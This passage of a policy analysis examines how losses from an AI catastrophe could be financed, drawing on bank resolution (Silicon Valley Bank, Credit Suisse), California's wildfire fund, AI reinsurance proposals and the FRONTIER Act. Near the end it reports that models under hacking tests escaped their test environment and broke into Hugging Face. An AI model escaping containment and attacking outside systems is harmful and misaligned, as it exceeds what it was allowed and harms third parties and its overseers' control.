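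The bank counted as well capitalized until shortly before it failed, so its capital ratios triggered no mandatory sanctions. Its reported equity of $15.5bn was more than 7% of its assets, while the well-capitalized category requires a leverage ratio of only 5%. Accounting rules let the bank exclude from its reported equity the fall in value of bonds it intended to hold to maturity. GAO noted after the failure that regulators had considered its 2011 proposal for triggers not based on capital but had never adopted any.

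Deposit insurance covered $250,000 per customer, and 94% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above that limit. Under the ordinary rules, those customers would have shared the loss. On March 12 the Treasury Secretary approved a systemic risk exception that let the FDIC protect every depositor at the bank and at Signature Bank, which had also just failed. The government did not protect the shareholders or certain bondholders.

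Other banks paid for this through a levy. FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025) puts the cost of protecting the uninsured depositors at $16.7bn, and 110 banking groups were still paying in September 2025. Each group paid in proportion to the uninsured deposits above $5bn that it held at the end of 2022. A group with $105bn of them owed 0.0336% of $100bn, or $33.6m, in each of the first seven quarters and slightly less in the eighth, about $265m in total. Insurers shrink to reduce their bills when they expect a guaranty fund levy, but banks could not do this because the FDIC used figures from before the failures. Depositors had their money within days, while the levy payments ran from June 2024 to March 2026.

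One large depositor, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company, did not get back its $1.71bn. The trust that took over the parent's claims sued the FDIC for the money, but in August 2026 Judge Beth Labson Freeman rejected the claim because the parent's own officers had negligently taken the risks that sank the bank (Stempel, 2026, *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse*). Those risks had cost the bank more than $5bn, which outweighed the deposit, according to Law360's *Judge Says Risky Investments Wipe SVB's $1.7B FDIC Claim*. The FDIC is also suing 17 former executives and directors. An AI scheme could similarly pay every outside victim at once while refusing to pay a parent company or business partner that had helped to cause the disaster.

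### Credit Suisse

Nine days after Silicon Valley Bank closed, the Swiss government arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, which was losing deposits rapidly. The authorities had a resolution plan ready but chose the merger. Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth about CHF 3bn. On the same day, the Swiss regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds, with a face value of about CHF 16.5bn. Holders of these bonds normally expect to be paid before shareholders.

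About 3,000 bondholders appealed, and on October 1, 2025, the Federal Administrative Court revoked the order (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). The court found that the bond contracts allowed a write-off only after a defined event, which had not occurred because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements. The state's support had given the bank cash without directly affecting its capital. The court also found no clear law that allowed FINMA to take the bondholders' property. The government had added such a power to an emergency ordinance on the day of the takeover, but the court found that provision unconstitutional.

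The court did not decide whether the bondholders should get their bonds back. FINMA appealed, and the case was still before the Swiss Supreme Court in late October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). Clancy and Wilkes warned in *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse’s AT1 debt* (2025) that UBS could end up owing billions. The Supreme Court has since sided with the government in two related disputes. One ruling, analysed in Feller and Frey's *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (2026), upheld the use of emergency powers and limited the state's liability. In October the Supreme Court found that the finance ministry had lawfully cut or cancelled bonuses for the bank's top three levels of management, although the lower court had thought the government could only suspend them.

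These victories may help FINMA, but the bondholders' case also depends on the wording of their contracts. For an AI scheme, the safer course is for the statute to set the order of losses and the trigger for imposing them before any developer fails. The trigger should not depend on capital alone, because both Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank met their capital requirements until they collapsed.

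### Whether investors came to expect losses

Bond investors became more cautious after 2008. In *The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (2025), Antje Berndt, Darrell Duffie and Yichao Zhu used market prices to estimate how likely investors thought the government was to bail out the largest American banks. The estimated probability fell substantially after Lehman's bankruptcy. At the same risk of insolvency, these banks also had to pay much more to borrow than before, as one would expect if lenders believed they might lose money.

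Banco Popular's resolution gave investors reason to believe that regulators would impose losses on holders of riskier bonds. GlobalCapital's *Bumpy road for the first successful BRRD resolution* called the outcome a message to that effect to markets across Europe. The write-off of Credit Suisse's AT1 bonds made the order of losses less certain. AT1 prices fell sharply, and European regulators quickly announced that they would still make shareholders lose first. New Swiss rules published in October 2025 also rank AT1 holders ahead of shareholders, according to JURIST's *Switzerland court rules 20 billion Credit bonds write-off unlawful* (2025).

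Large depositors, by contrast, learned to expect protection when two American banks failed and the government covered deposits above the insured limit. If a state rescued the business customers of a failed AI developer in this way, other customers would have less reason to check whether their own supplier was safe. Protecting bystanders would not weaken this incentive.

### Closing the company and keeping the service

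In the $60bn example, officials might settle the state's $40bn claim for $5bn because hospitals and government departments rely on the developer's models. Resolution would let them collect the debt without ending the service. The authority would take over the developer, cancel its shares and transfer the business to a buyer or to a bridge company that the state would control for a few months.

Suppose the developer's assets would fetch $40bn if sold separately and $55bn if sold as a working business. Selling the business whole would leave the state bearing $5bn of the loss instead of $20bn. The shareholders lose the company either way. If they expect a $5bn settlement, the yearly penalty for skipping the safeguard is $50m. A credible threat of resolution would therefore raise it back to at least $400m.

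Resolution, however, is designed to divide up losses, not to punish a breach. If the business sold for $90bn, the state would recover its $60bn and the shareholders would be entitled to the remaining $30bn. Under the European principle that nobody should do worse than in an insolvency, the state could not confiscate a solvent developer just because it had broken a safety condition. To punish the breach, the state would need fines or the sanctions that apply before a failure. Resolution can impose losses on managers, though. The Swiss bonus ruling supports a rule that executives lose unpaid bonuses when the state has to step in, and the statute could also require executives who have already left to repay bonuses they received.

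Ordinary bankruptcy can keep a firm running too, as it did for the Californian utility PG&E, which supplied electricity throughout its bankruptcy. But a power company owns its network, and its customers can't easily go elsewhere. An AI developer's customers could leave within days if they doubted that the service would last, so the authority would almost immediately have to announce a buyer or guarantee the service.

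Banco Popular's branches could open the next morning because they had not caused its losses, but a developer's model may have caused the disaster, and keeping it in service could cause another. The authority would have to judge each model separately, perhaps going back to an older version or moving critical customers to a competitor. It would need staff who can test models, which a bank resolution authority does not have.

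### Victims rank behind depositors

American and European law puts insured depositors ahead of ordinary creditors, but people with claims for damages usually have no such priority. If the developer also owes $20bn in unsecured debt to suppliers and lenders, its $40bn must cover $80bn of claims. Each creditor gets 50 cents on the dollar, so the victims receive $30bn of the $60bn they are owed. If public cover has already paid them, the state takes their place, recovers the $30bn and is left $30bn short instead of $20bn.

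A statute could give victims, and the state once it has paid them, the same priority as insured depositors. Lenders would then charge developers more, or insist on security over particular assets, and secured claims would usually rank ahead even of a preferred claim. A lien like the one reactor owners grant to the nuclear regulator would avoid part of this problem if the state obtained it before lenders obtained theirs.

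The European list of debts that a bail-in cannot reduce includes insured deposits, wages and bills from essential suppliers, but not damages owed to injured people. If the rules for AI developers copied this list, a bail-in could reduce victims' compensation.

### Bail-in with almost no debt

Bail-in rescues a bank by cutting what it owes to investors. After a disaster, most of an AI developer's debt would be to the people it had harmed, so there would be little other debt to cut. Developers have financed themselves largely by selling shares, and loans for data centres are often secured on the chips or buildings. Cancelling the shares would remove the owners but would not raise cash for victims.

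Requiring developers to issue loss-absorbing bonds would not solve this by itself. If a developer borrowed $20bn and spent it on training a model, cancelling the bonds after a disaster would stop the bondholders competing with the victims for the developer's $40bn of assets, but it would not add to those assets.

The bonds would help if the $20bn stayed in a trust. Insurers already do this with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn extra interest and lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. In the $60bn example, the trust and the developer's own assets would together cover the whole loss. Investors would want at least $100m a year in extra interest for a 0.5% chance of losing everything, and $200m if they learned that the developer had dropped the safeguard. This would make the breach costly before any disaster, but only while investors could see whether the safeguard was on.

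### Staff, weights and rented computers

The buyer of a bank gets loans and bonds that keep paying interest whoever owns them. The buyer of an AI developer gets model weights (the models' parameters), staff who know how to run the models, and contracts for computing power, all of which can lose value quickly.

A bridge company can lose its staff. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened within days to move to Microsoft. Employees of AI companies receive much of their pay in shares, so wiping out the shareholders would destroy many employees' savings and remove a large part of their reason to stay. The bridge company would need money for retention bonuses or new shares, at least for the people who maintain the safeguards.

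The computers that run a developer's models often belong to a cloud company. European bank law stops suppliers from ending a contract just because a bank has entered resolution, provided that the bank keeps paying. An AI statute would need the same rule, and the authority would need cash from the first day to keep paying suppliers. If running the models cost $1bn a month and finding a buyer took six months, the authority would need $6bn, less whatever customers still paid. The cloud company might also be a rival developer that would benefit if the customers left.

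The weights are easy to transfer but also easy to copy, so someone could steal them during the confusion. They also lose value as competitors release better models, which gives the authority little time to sell. The most likely buyers would be other leading developers, and a sale to one of them would leave the state dependent on even fewer companies.

### Failure plans for AI developers

There is still little work on how a leading AI developer might fail in an orderly way. Developers' published safety policies mainly concern preventing a disaster. Much of the writing about AI companies that fail comes from bankruptcy lawyers, who are interested in smaller firms and in what creditors can sell.

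Lowenstein Sandler, an American law firm, wrote in 2026 that more AI bankruptcies were likely. It singled out companies that exaggerate their AI to attract investors and companies that depend on infrastructure they may not own or control. The second group includes any developer that rents its computers. *The New Distressed Asset*, by the law firm Spencer Fane, argues that the most valuable assets may never appear on the balance sheet. Its examples include staff messages, engineering records and human feedback on models, which other developers could buy to train their own systems. These records may also be the only evidence of whether a developer broke a safety condition, so a resolution authority should secure a complete copy before it sells anything.

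Large banks must write resolution plans, often called living wills, that explain how an authority could close them safely. American regulators are now reducing these requirements. Law360's *FDIC's Hill Eyes Resolution Planning, Assessment Changes* reported in June 2026 that FDIC chairman Travis Hill wanted to scale them back for large banks. Bautzer (2026), in *FDIC relearns SVB lessons in resolution tinkering*, found that the changes had supporters but that concerns remained.

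An AI developer's plan could be fairly short. It would name the customers for whom an interruption would be dangerous and the model each could switch to, list the employees and computing contracts needed to run the service, and show how the first few months would be funded. It would also provide for a trustee to hold an encrypted copy of the weights and safety software. The state could make an approved plan a condition of cover and test it before a crisis, for instance by having a separate team run a model from the trustee's copy for a week.

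## From 2019: California's wildfire fund pays first and judges the utility afterwards

Three private companies deliver electricity to about 11.5 million customers in California, and a fire started by their power lines can cost more than the company responsible can pay. The state cannot simply close a company that so many homes depend on. Since 2019, California has used a public fund with safety conditions to cover the largest of these losses. The fund is the closest working example of what a state might do for AI developers, although Congress had already tried a simpler version for oil spills.

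### The oil spill fund

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Alaska. The Act makes the owner or operator of a ship or oil facility pay for a spill even if it was not careless, but normally only up to a limit. Someone who loses money in a spill first asks the spiller for compensation. If the spiller does not settle within 90 days, the claimant can turn to the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, whose money has come mainly from a tax on oil. The fund pays the claimant, takes over the claim and bills the spiller.

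The U.S. Code's *Title 33* limits an offshore oil platform's liability to the full cost of the clean-up plus $75m for other damage, before adjustment for inflation. The spiller loses this limit if its gross negligence, wilful misconduct or violation of a federal safety, construction or operating rule caused the spill. It also loses the limit if it fails to report the spill or refuses to help clean it up. Some insurance laws similarly require a violation to have caused the loss. But oil-spill claimants don't have to prove that link, because the fund can pay what the spiller does not, up to a maximum for each spill.

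Ordinary carelessness is not enough to remove the liability limit. In *National Shipping Co. of Saudi Arabia v. Moran Trade Corp. of Del* (1997), as summarised by ELR, a tugboat captain failed to control his vessel properly during a manoeuvre and oil spilled. The court held the tug's owner negligent but still limited its liability to $500,000.

The reporting rule would suit AI because a developer that hid an incident would lose its cap even if it had broken no other condition.

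### How PG&E paid its victims in shares

PG&E supplies power to much of northern and central California. Its equipment started several of the major fires of 2017 and 2018, including the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. California courts can make a utility pay for fire damage from its equipment even if the utility was not careless. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019.

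PG&E settled with individual victims for $13.5bn, half in cash and half in its shares. A trust for the victims received about 477 million shares, or 22% of the company. The shares had to sell for about $14 each to be worth the promised $6.75bn, but they traded at around $9 when PG&E left bankruptcy in July 2020. The trust sold them gradually as the price recovered, and eventually paid victims about 70% of the amounts it had approved. Insurers, which were reclaiming what they had paid their customers, settled for $11bn, all in cash.

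The victims' compensation therefore depended on the share price of the company that had burned down their homes. Another large fire, or a heavy fine for the last one, would have reduced what they received. Shares in an AI developer would be an even riskier form of payment, because its customers can leave more easily than PG&E's. If a developer has to hand over shares, the state should take them and pay the victims in cash.

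### Who pays into the wildfire fund

Lawmakers created the fund in July 2019, while PG&E was bankrupt. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1054* (2019) let a bankrupt utility join only if it resolved its bankruptcy by June 30, 2020, on terms that provided for the victims of its earlier fires. The deadline put pressure on everyone to settle, including victims who disliked being paid in shares.

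The fund was designed to pay about $21bn in claims. The utilities' shareholders contributed $7.5bn at the start and pay another $300m a year, which the utilities may not add to customers' bills. Customers pay a separate charge that raises about $900m a year until 2036, and the state can borrow against that revenue.

Each utility's share depends mainly on how much land and how many miles of power line it has in high-fire-risk areas, with a reduction for earlier spending on prevention. The last column of the table shows the most each utility would have had to repay after a fire, based on 2023 figures in the California Wildfire Fund's *Appendix 1* (2024).

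| Utility | Initial contribution | Yearly contribution | Cap on repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PG&E | $4.8bn | $193m | $3.3bn |
| Southern California Edison | $2.4bn | $95m | $3.9bn |
| San Diego Gas & Electric | $0.3bn | $13m | $1.2bn |

The fund covers only claims above $1bn in a calendar year, or above the insurance the utility must carry if that is higher. The state owes nothing beyond the money in the fund. If the fund ran out, the utility would still owe its victims, who would be in much the same position as PG&E's victims.

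### From the certificate to the bill

Each utility can apply every year for a safety certificate. To qualify, it must have an approved wildfire prevention plan and show that it is carrying the plan out. It must also have a safety committee on its board, report regularly to the regulator, and tie executives' bonuses to safety.

After a fire, the utility settles with the victims or loses to them in court, then asks the fund for the money. The California Earthquake Authority, the public body that runs the fund, checks that each settlement was a reasonable business decision. It does not ask whether the utility caused the fire by breaking a safety rule, so a breach does not delay or reduce what the fund pays.

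The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the utility's prices, reviews its conduct only after the utility has paid nearly all the claims. The utility must then apply for a ruling on whether it acted reasonably. The commission compares its conduct with what a reasonable utility would have done in good faith with the information available at the time, which need not be the best possible practice. It can approve all or part of the costs. Its staff should propose a decision within 12 months, or 18 if there is good cause for delay.

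Normally the utility has to prove that it acted reasonably. If it held a valid certificate when the fire started, the commission presumes that it did. If another party to the case raises a serious doubt, the utility again has to prove that it acted reasonably.

The utility must repay the fund for any costs that the commission rejects, up to a cap. The cap is 20% of the shareholders' investment in the utility's power lines and related equipment, minus anything the utility has already had to repay over a three-year period. According to the California Wildfire Fund's *Participating Utility Companies*, the cap does not apply if the utility had no valid certificate at the time of the fire, or if the administrator finds that the utility acted with conscious or wilful disregard for the rights and safety of others.

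Suppose an Edison fire causes $10bn of damage. Edison's insurance pays the first $1bn and the fund pays $9bn. If the commission decides that $5.4bn of this resulted from unreasonable conduct, Edison repays $3.9bn. Without a certificate, it would repay the full $5.4bn.

The fund has a lien on the utility's revenue to secure this debt, but the lien ranks behind those of the utility's secured lenders and does not cover the utility's land. It is weaker than the lien that American reactor owners give their regulator.

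### The Eaton fire

On January 7, 2025, a fire broke out in Southern California Edison's territory and spread through Altadena, near Los Angeles, killing 19 people. Fire officials have since concluded that Edison's equipment started it, according to Claims Journal's *Edison Equipment Blamed for Deadly Eaton Fire in Los Angeles* (2026).

The fund had covered only two earlier fires, both PG&E's, and had paid $1.13bn for them by June 2026. That left a little under $20bn for Eaton. The California Catastrophe Response Council (2026), which oversees the fund, considers it too early to estimate Eaton's total cost but warns that the fire could exhaust the fund.

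Lawmakers responded in September 2025 with Senate Bill 254, which created a separate account of about $18bn. It covers only fires that start on or after September 19, 2025, so it can't pay Eaton's victims. Shareholders will provide half the money, starting in 2029, and customers the other half, starting in 2036. The account still held no money in mid-2026, although the state can borrow to fill it sooner. A state study found that California would need about $36bn, twice the size of the new account, for a 75% chance of keeping a fund solvent for 20 years, according to United Policyholders' *California Faces $36 Billion Price Tag to Build Durable Wildfire Catastrophe Fund*.

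Survivors have to deal with Edison first, although the fund was supposed to make payment quick. In October 2025 Edison opened a programme that makes direct offers to people who would rather not sue. By April 2026 it had made more than 1,400 offers worth $475m and paid $95m to 735 claimants. The offers had passed $750m by July, according to Claims Journal's *California Utility Says It's Offered $750M in Program for Eaton Fire Victims* (2026). Southern California Edison (2026) counted more than 12,000 participants.

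Even so, *Why quick compensation hasn't replaced Eaton fire lawsuits* (Dixon, 2026) reported in October that only a fraction of survivors had used the programme, which Edison planned to close to new claims on November 30. Others are suing, and in late October a judge ruled that Edison must face trial on a central claim in their lawsuits (Claims Journal, *Edison Must Face Jury Over Equipment's Role in Massive 2025 Fire*, 2026).

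By the end of June 2026, almost 18 months after the fire, Edison had not asked the fund to pay any Eaton claims, although the fund agreed in May to advance it money to settle sooner. A direct claim on the state would spare an AI developer's victims some of this delay.

The review of a utility's conduct takes much longer. PG&E's first fire under the scheme, the Kincade Fire, burned in October 2019. PG&E applied for its review in November 2025, and the CPUC's *New Filings* (2026) lists a proposed decision of November 13, 2026, that would let it recover costs from that fire and from the Dixie Fire of 2021. The commission normally has to wait 30 days before voting on it. Seven years after the law passed, no utility has had to repay anything, so the cap is untested. An AI developer's assets could disappear in that time, so the state would need security in advance.

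### Criticism of the certificate and the cap

Critics say the certificate is too easy to get. The requirements mostly concern plans, committees and reports. To be in good standing, a utility need only have agreed to carry out the findings of its latest safety review. The state must issue the certificate if the paperwork meets the requirements, and an old certificate stays valid until officials decide whether to renew it. In 2022 California's state auditor found that officials had approved some utilities' prevention plans despite serious deficiencies. Edison held a valid certificate when the Eaton fire began, so the commission will presume that it acted reasonably unless somebody raises a serious doubt.

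The cap is also low compared with the possible losses. If the Eaton fire used up the fund's remaining $20bn and the commission rejected every dollar, Edison would repay about $3.9bn, or a fifth, based on the 2023 figures. Customers and the shareholders of all three utilities would in effect bear the rest through their contributions to the fund.

Defenders of the certificate can point to other safeguards. Utilities must report their progress every quarter, outside evaluators check whether they have followed their plans, and a utility with an approved plan can still be penalized for breaking other rules. If the certificate were harder to get, a careful utility might be denied one over a minor failing and be exposed to unlimited repayment.

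The main argument for the cap is that customers pay for a utility's financial trouble. The California Legislature reasoned that utilities need affordable capital to make their networks safer, and that it also lowers customers' bills. Recent events give this argument some support. *Newsom returns to a defining California fight* (Austin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked lawmakers to limit what utilities must pay fire victims and their lawyers. The proposal failed, and PG&E announced that it would postpone about $2bn of investment to strengthen its finances (Vacar and Rasmus, 2026, *PGE to defer $2B in capital investments after wildfire reforms collapse*). PG&E had an interest in showing lawmakers that their decision had consequences, but investors do have reason to worry about a company that could owe billions after a single fire.

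The more serious problem is how sharply a utility's liability rises when it loses the cap. Edison's cap is $3.9bn, or 20% of its shareholders' investment of about $19.4bn in the network. If Edison lost the cap after a $20bn fire, the repayment could wipe out that investment. Officials would have to choose between collecting a fifth of the money and risking another utility bankruptcy, so they might be reluctant to find wilful disregard even when the evidence supported it. They would be more willing to penalise a utility if the cap rose in steps with the seriousness of the breach.

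### A $5bn cap on an AI developer

In the running example, the developer's expected bill for skipping the safeguard is $400m a year if repayment has no cap. A $5bn cap reduces the bill to $50m, well below the $300m of expected harm that the safeguard prevents.

| Repayment rule | Expected yearly bill for skipping the safeguard |
|---|---|
| No cap | $400m |
| $5bn cap in every case | $50m |
| $5bn cap, lost if the breach caused the disaster | $225m |
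| $5bn cap, lost if the developer has no certificate | $50m with a certificate, $400m without |

The third rule is similar to the one for oil spills. The breach accounts for half of the 1% yearly risk of a disaster. If investigators can always tell whether the breach caused the disaster, the developer has a 0.5% chance each year of owing $40bn and a 0.5% chance of owing $5bn. On average, that comes to $200m plus $25m, or $225m a year.

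California's certificate rule works well against a developer that would otherwise lose its certificate. But a developer that passed its yearly review in January and switched off the safeguard in February would keep its certificate, its cap and the presumption that it had behaved reasonably. If that presumption let it escape repayment half the time, its expected bill would fall again, to $25m.

The exception for wilful disregard could close part of this gap. If *q* is the chance that officials find wilful disregard after a disaster, the expected yearly bill in millions of dollars is 50 + 350*q*. For the bill to reach $300m, officials would have to make that finding after about 71% of disasters, against a company they might not want to bankrupt.

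A better certificate would depend on the safeguards themselves and lapse automatically when a developer switches one off. The developer would lose its cap from that moment, and no one would have to prove what its executives were thinking. The state would still need logs to show when the safeguard was off.

The case for a cap is also weaker for AI developers than for utilities. California decides how much profit a utility may earn, and the utility's customers pay more when its borrowing costs rise. An AI developer sets its own prices, and its shareholders keep the gains from a successful model, so they can reasonably bear more of the loss when a breach leads to a disaster.

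## 2024 to 2026: proposals for public AI reinsurance and what they say about breach

American AI developers have no equivalent of California's wildfire fund. In September 2026 CSIS was still urging Congress to prepare a federal backstop for AI catastrophes, and warned that without data on AI losses, lawmakers would have little basis for designing it. China has moved further. In March 2026 four government bodies issued guidelines calling for a national reserve to support insurance for AI and other priority technologies, with pilots in three regions. The guidelines mainly aim to speed up adoption of the technology.

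Since 2024 several writers have published plans for public cover in the United States. They explain how to divide a large loss among insurers, developers and the state, but say very little about what happens to victims if the developer has breached the conditions of cover.

### The cover developers have now

The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, released three AI exclusions that insurers could use from January 2026. Most insurers that have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI have adopted these exclusions. In July the office confirmed it was working on more exclusions, for AI agents that act with little human supervision.

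Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of RAND, a research organisation, read insurers' regulatory filings and found that the largest group neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes AI losses, according to Hinton (2026), *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. A business insured by one of them may learn what its policy covers only after a loss. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers did not have to defend it against thousands of claims about social media addiction.

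The leading developers have little cover for the risks that a backstop would address. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300m for emerging AI risks, which is 0.5% of the loss in the $60bn example and far below the $20bn that Trout estimated as the most a single company could buy. Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of the $1.5bn it agreed to pay to settle copyright claims. Anthropic also warns in its IPO filing that losses from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to pay (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

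Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A captive adds no outside money unless it buys reinsurance. It would also make a poor first layer beneath public cover, because the developer would in effect decide whether it had breached its own insurance policy.

### A state indemnity with a fee for each training run

Under Trout's 2024 plan, the state would indemnify developers directly. Anyone training a model above a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run, based on the risk of disaster. Trout contrasts this with the indemnity fees that reactor owners paid, which depended on a plant's maximum power, so an owner could not lower the fee by running the plant more safely.

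To estimate the risk, a government agency would regularly survey experts, including the developers. It would reward them using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which each expert gives an estimate and also predicts how the others will answer. Suppose 30% of the experts put the chance of a disaster at 1%, but the experts had predicted, on average, that only 20% would. That answer is more common than expected, so the experts who gave it earn a bonus. In theory, experts earn the most by answering honestly, as long as most of the others do too.

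A developer would still want to understate the risk, because it pays the fee. The agency could therefore ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. Developers might then agree to give low estimates for one another, so Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers.

A developer can break this plan's rules by missing the survey or colluding, but no rule requires it to keep a safeguard running. A developer that switches one off should face a higher fee at its next training run if the experts find out. If the fee depended only on computing power, five similar developers would share the cost of the extra risk. Dropping the safeguard would add $300m a year to the expected harm, but the careless developer's fee would rise by only $60m for each year of added risk.

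### Layered cover and a mutual

Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, proposed three tiers of coverage. Developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of a catastrophe, and the federal government would reinsure rare, extreme losses. "Adaptive eligibility criteria" would allow the conditions for joining to change as the technology does.

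Trout and colleagues, like CSIS, favour layers of cover modelled on nuclear insurance, with public money above the industry's. CSIS describes the AI version as having about $500m of private cover and a pool in the low tens of billions. In Trout and colleagues' report, however, the $500m figure is for the nuclear scheme, and the proportions of the AI layers are only illustrative. Trout and colleagues also suggest that the government could give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model helps people build weapons or attack computers. Private evaluators could not produce these scores, which might reveal that a developer had misdescribed its model.

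CSIS wants the law to define in advance which kinds of model failure qualify, how large the losses must be, and which official certifies the event. It cites the pharmaceutical company Merck, whose insurers claimed that an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4bn of losses from a 2017 cyberattack. The case settled only in January 2024. Clear definitions would reduce such disputes, but a certification test can also leave victims out, as the test for the nuclear waiver did at Three Mile Island.

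The newest proposal is a mutual insurer for the leading AI companies, described in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026). It would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pool safety research. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an earlier article by the same three writers, cites the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. If the law made developers pay one another's unpaid damages, they might set up a mutual without being told to, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2025).

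A mutual may be strict with victims as well as with careless members. The shipping clubs, which are also mutuals, defended their pay-first clauses in the House of Lords.

Some of these writers and sponsors have an interest in the result. Trout, Kvist and Dattani work for the same underwriting company. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea of licensed safety verifiers, sponsored the CSIS paper, which recommends using such verifiers.

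### Four questions for each plan

The table covers Stetler's abstract, the published summary of the mutual, and the section on insuring catastrophes in Trout and colleagues' report. "Silent" means the text gives no rule.

| Plan | Does a breach end cover? | Can victims claim directly? | Is there recourse against the developer? | What leads to exclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State indemnity (Trout) | Silent | Silent | Silent | A developer that missed the last survey may not train a new frontier model |
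| Three tiers (Stetler) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Failing the eligibility criteria, which the abstract does not list |
| Layers (Trout and colleagues) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Staged backstop (CSIS) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Mutual (Dattani) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent, although the mutual would enforce standards |

These proposals were mostly meant to show that public cover was possible, and a legislature could add the missing rules on breach. But if it enacted a proposal without those rules, ordinary insurance law would apply, and victims could lose their compensation because of a developer's breach.

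The danger to victims is clearest in Trout and colleagues' layered proposal, because the government might ask for security measures in return for its promise to pay. If the contract includes those conditions, somebody has to decide what happens when a developer breaches them.

### The $60bn disaster under two of the plans

Suppose the developer with $40bn in assets secretly switches off its safeguard, and the $60bn disaster follows. Under Trout's indemnity, the developer has broken no condition, so the state pays the whole sum. The outcome is the same as under unconditional payment, apart from the fees.

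Suppose that under the layered plan, private insurance covers the first $500m, a pool of five developers covers the next $19.5bn in equal shares, and the state covers the last $40bn. The private policy requires the safeguard to be on. If the safeguard is off and the upper layers follow the private policy's terms, no layer pays, and the victims share the developer's assets. If the layers pay despite the breach but have no recourse against the developer, it owes only its share of the pool.

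| Who pays or receives | State indemnity | Layers that follow the private policy | Layers that pay despite the breach, without recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims receive | $60bn | $40bn | $60bn |
| Careless developer pays | $0 | $40bn | $3.9bn |
| Other four developers pay | $0 | $0 | $15.6bn |
| Private insurer pays | None involved | $0 | $0.5bn |
| State pays | $60bn | $0 | $40bn |

In the last column, dropping the safeguard adds only $19.5m a year to the developer's expected pool payments, so the developer would drop any safeguard that cost more than that.

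With recourse added, the developer could lose its full $40bn under either plan. But with layers, several payers would claim the same assets, which raises the question of who is repaid first. After paying its $3.9bn into the pool, the developer would have $36.1bn left, and the other payers would have spent $56.1bn. If the state ranked first, it would recover all but $3.9bn of its money, and the private insurer and the four careful developers would lose the whole $16.1bn they had paid. If the insurer and those developers ranked first, the state would bear the entire $20bn shortfall.

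Repaying the other developers first would reward careful companies, but taxpayers were no more at fault than those companies. One compromise would be to divide the recovered money in proportion to what each had paid. The choice also affects behaviour, because a developer that expects to lose its pool contribution has more reason to watch its competitors.

### Which rules the developer would have to break

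A condition of cover needs to be based on a clear duty. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, contains several duties that could be used. Developers with more than $50m of revenue and at least $1bn of AI spending over the previous three years would have to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An outside auditor would check their compliance every year.

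The largest developers, with more than $5bn of revenue and at least $10bn of AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a government-licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would assess whether the framework and safeguards were adequate and report to the developer and the regulator at the same time. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to tell both within seven days. Developers would have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

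Breaking these duties could bring a fine of up to $1m per violation per day, or up to $365m for a violation lasting a year. That is far more than the Energy Department's contractors face, and a little more than the $300m of expected harm that dropping the safeguard adds in the running example. But the regulator would have to catch more than 80% of such violations for the expected fine to match that harm.

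The framework is a weaker basis for a condition of cover because the developer writes it. A developer could drop a safeguard by rewriting the framework and publishing its reasons within 30 days. Regulators would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and for the largest developers a verifier might object. But the part of the bill on verifiers sets fines for matters such as refusing access, reporting late or misleading the regulator. It sets no fine for failing to make a repair that the verifier recommends, although regulations could require such repairs.

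A public reinsurer could solve this by writing the safeguards into its own contract, so that the developer would need its consent to change them. The reinsurer could still use the verifier's reports as evidence.

The current American commitments are voluntary. Under an accord signed at the White House in September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, Reuters reported that month. A reinsurer could easily check whether a company had hired an auditor, but would learn little about its safeguards from that alone. In October the administration's AI task force also told developers to disclose incidents immediately or face unspecified consequences, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). A condition that vague would invite litigation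 if a state used it to reclaim billions.

### Victims need a valid claim first

If the developer owes the victims nothing, none of the rules on breach will help them.

American courts have barely begun to decide when a developer is liable for what its AI system does. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack with their safety guardrails off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked for a full log of what the models had done and $100m worth of computing power for shared defences. By September OpenAI had not agreed.

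California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. A court will have to consider how much care a developer owes outsiders when it tests a dangerous system, and there are few precedents. Eastland quotes Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, who says it is unsettled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm. Users may share responsibility for what they tell a model to do.

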